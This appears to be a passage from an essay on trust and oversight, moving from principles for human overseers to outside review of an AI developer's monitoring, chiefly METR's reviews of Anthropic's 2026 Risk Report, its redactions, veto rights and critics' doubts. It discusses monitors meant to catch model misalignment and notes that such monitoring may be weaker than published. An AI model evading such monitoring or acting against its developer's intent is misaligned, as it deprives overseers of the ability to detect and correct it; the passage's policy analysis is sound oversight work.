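These principles address incentives better than competence. Rotating overseers helps if they have become careless, but it also removes people who have learned where the system goes wrong. Collective decisions can make up for individual weaknesses if people judge independently. If three physicians each recognise 70 per cent of wrong labels, a majority vote will catch about 78 per cent. The gain is smaller if all three see the classifier's label first and it influences them in the same way, and three readings take three times as much work.

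Laux's principles also do not establish how many errors the overseers catch. A hospital could follow all six and its physicians could still miss most of the wrong labels, though transparency and independent audits would make this easier to discover. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is therefore a useful addition. Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions, which already owe citizens reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal. A private company may not accept the same obligations unless a law or contract requires it to.

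O'Neill's worry about controls applies here too, since physicians who face audits, rotation and appeals may feel that nobody trusts them. Sztompka would answer that citizens can want regular elections without suspecting a particular official. Similarly, a hospital does not accuse anyone when it audits every department on a fixed schedule, but it would be accusing Bob if it audited only him.

### Outsiders who check a developer's monitoring

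Some monitoring takes place inside AI companies, where the public can't see it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the automated reviews and blocks the company uses to monitor its own staff's use of its models. It also describes how the company tests these safeguards and their important limitations. The report argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely, partly on the grounds that the safeguards would probably catch some kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends.

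A reader can do little to test that claim. Anthropic runs the monitoring, evaluates it and decides which details to publish, a concentration of roles that Laux's principles are meant to prevent. Anthropic therefore had outsiders, including the evaluation organisation METR, review the report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the section of the report that depends most on monitoring. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

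METR had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security, but someone who read only the public version would have had reason to trust the monitoring more than METR did.

The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR checked Anthropic's account of its monitoring but did not test the monitoring itself. If Anthropic had missed a failure, METR would probably have missed it too. By contrast, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared other material as well as drafts of the report.

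Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed wording and clarified some points after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a veto right makes a series of reviews harder to interpret. If a company blocked the most critical ones, the public would see only the others and might take them as typical.

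METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review draws on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

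Critics doubt that better access is enough. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees.

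METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it merely approves what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had already found that the section in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR has less authority than a bank supervisor, who works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring but cannot require the company to improve it.
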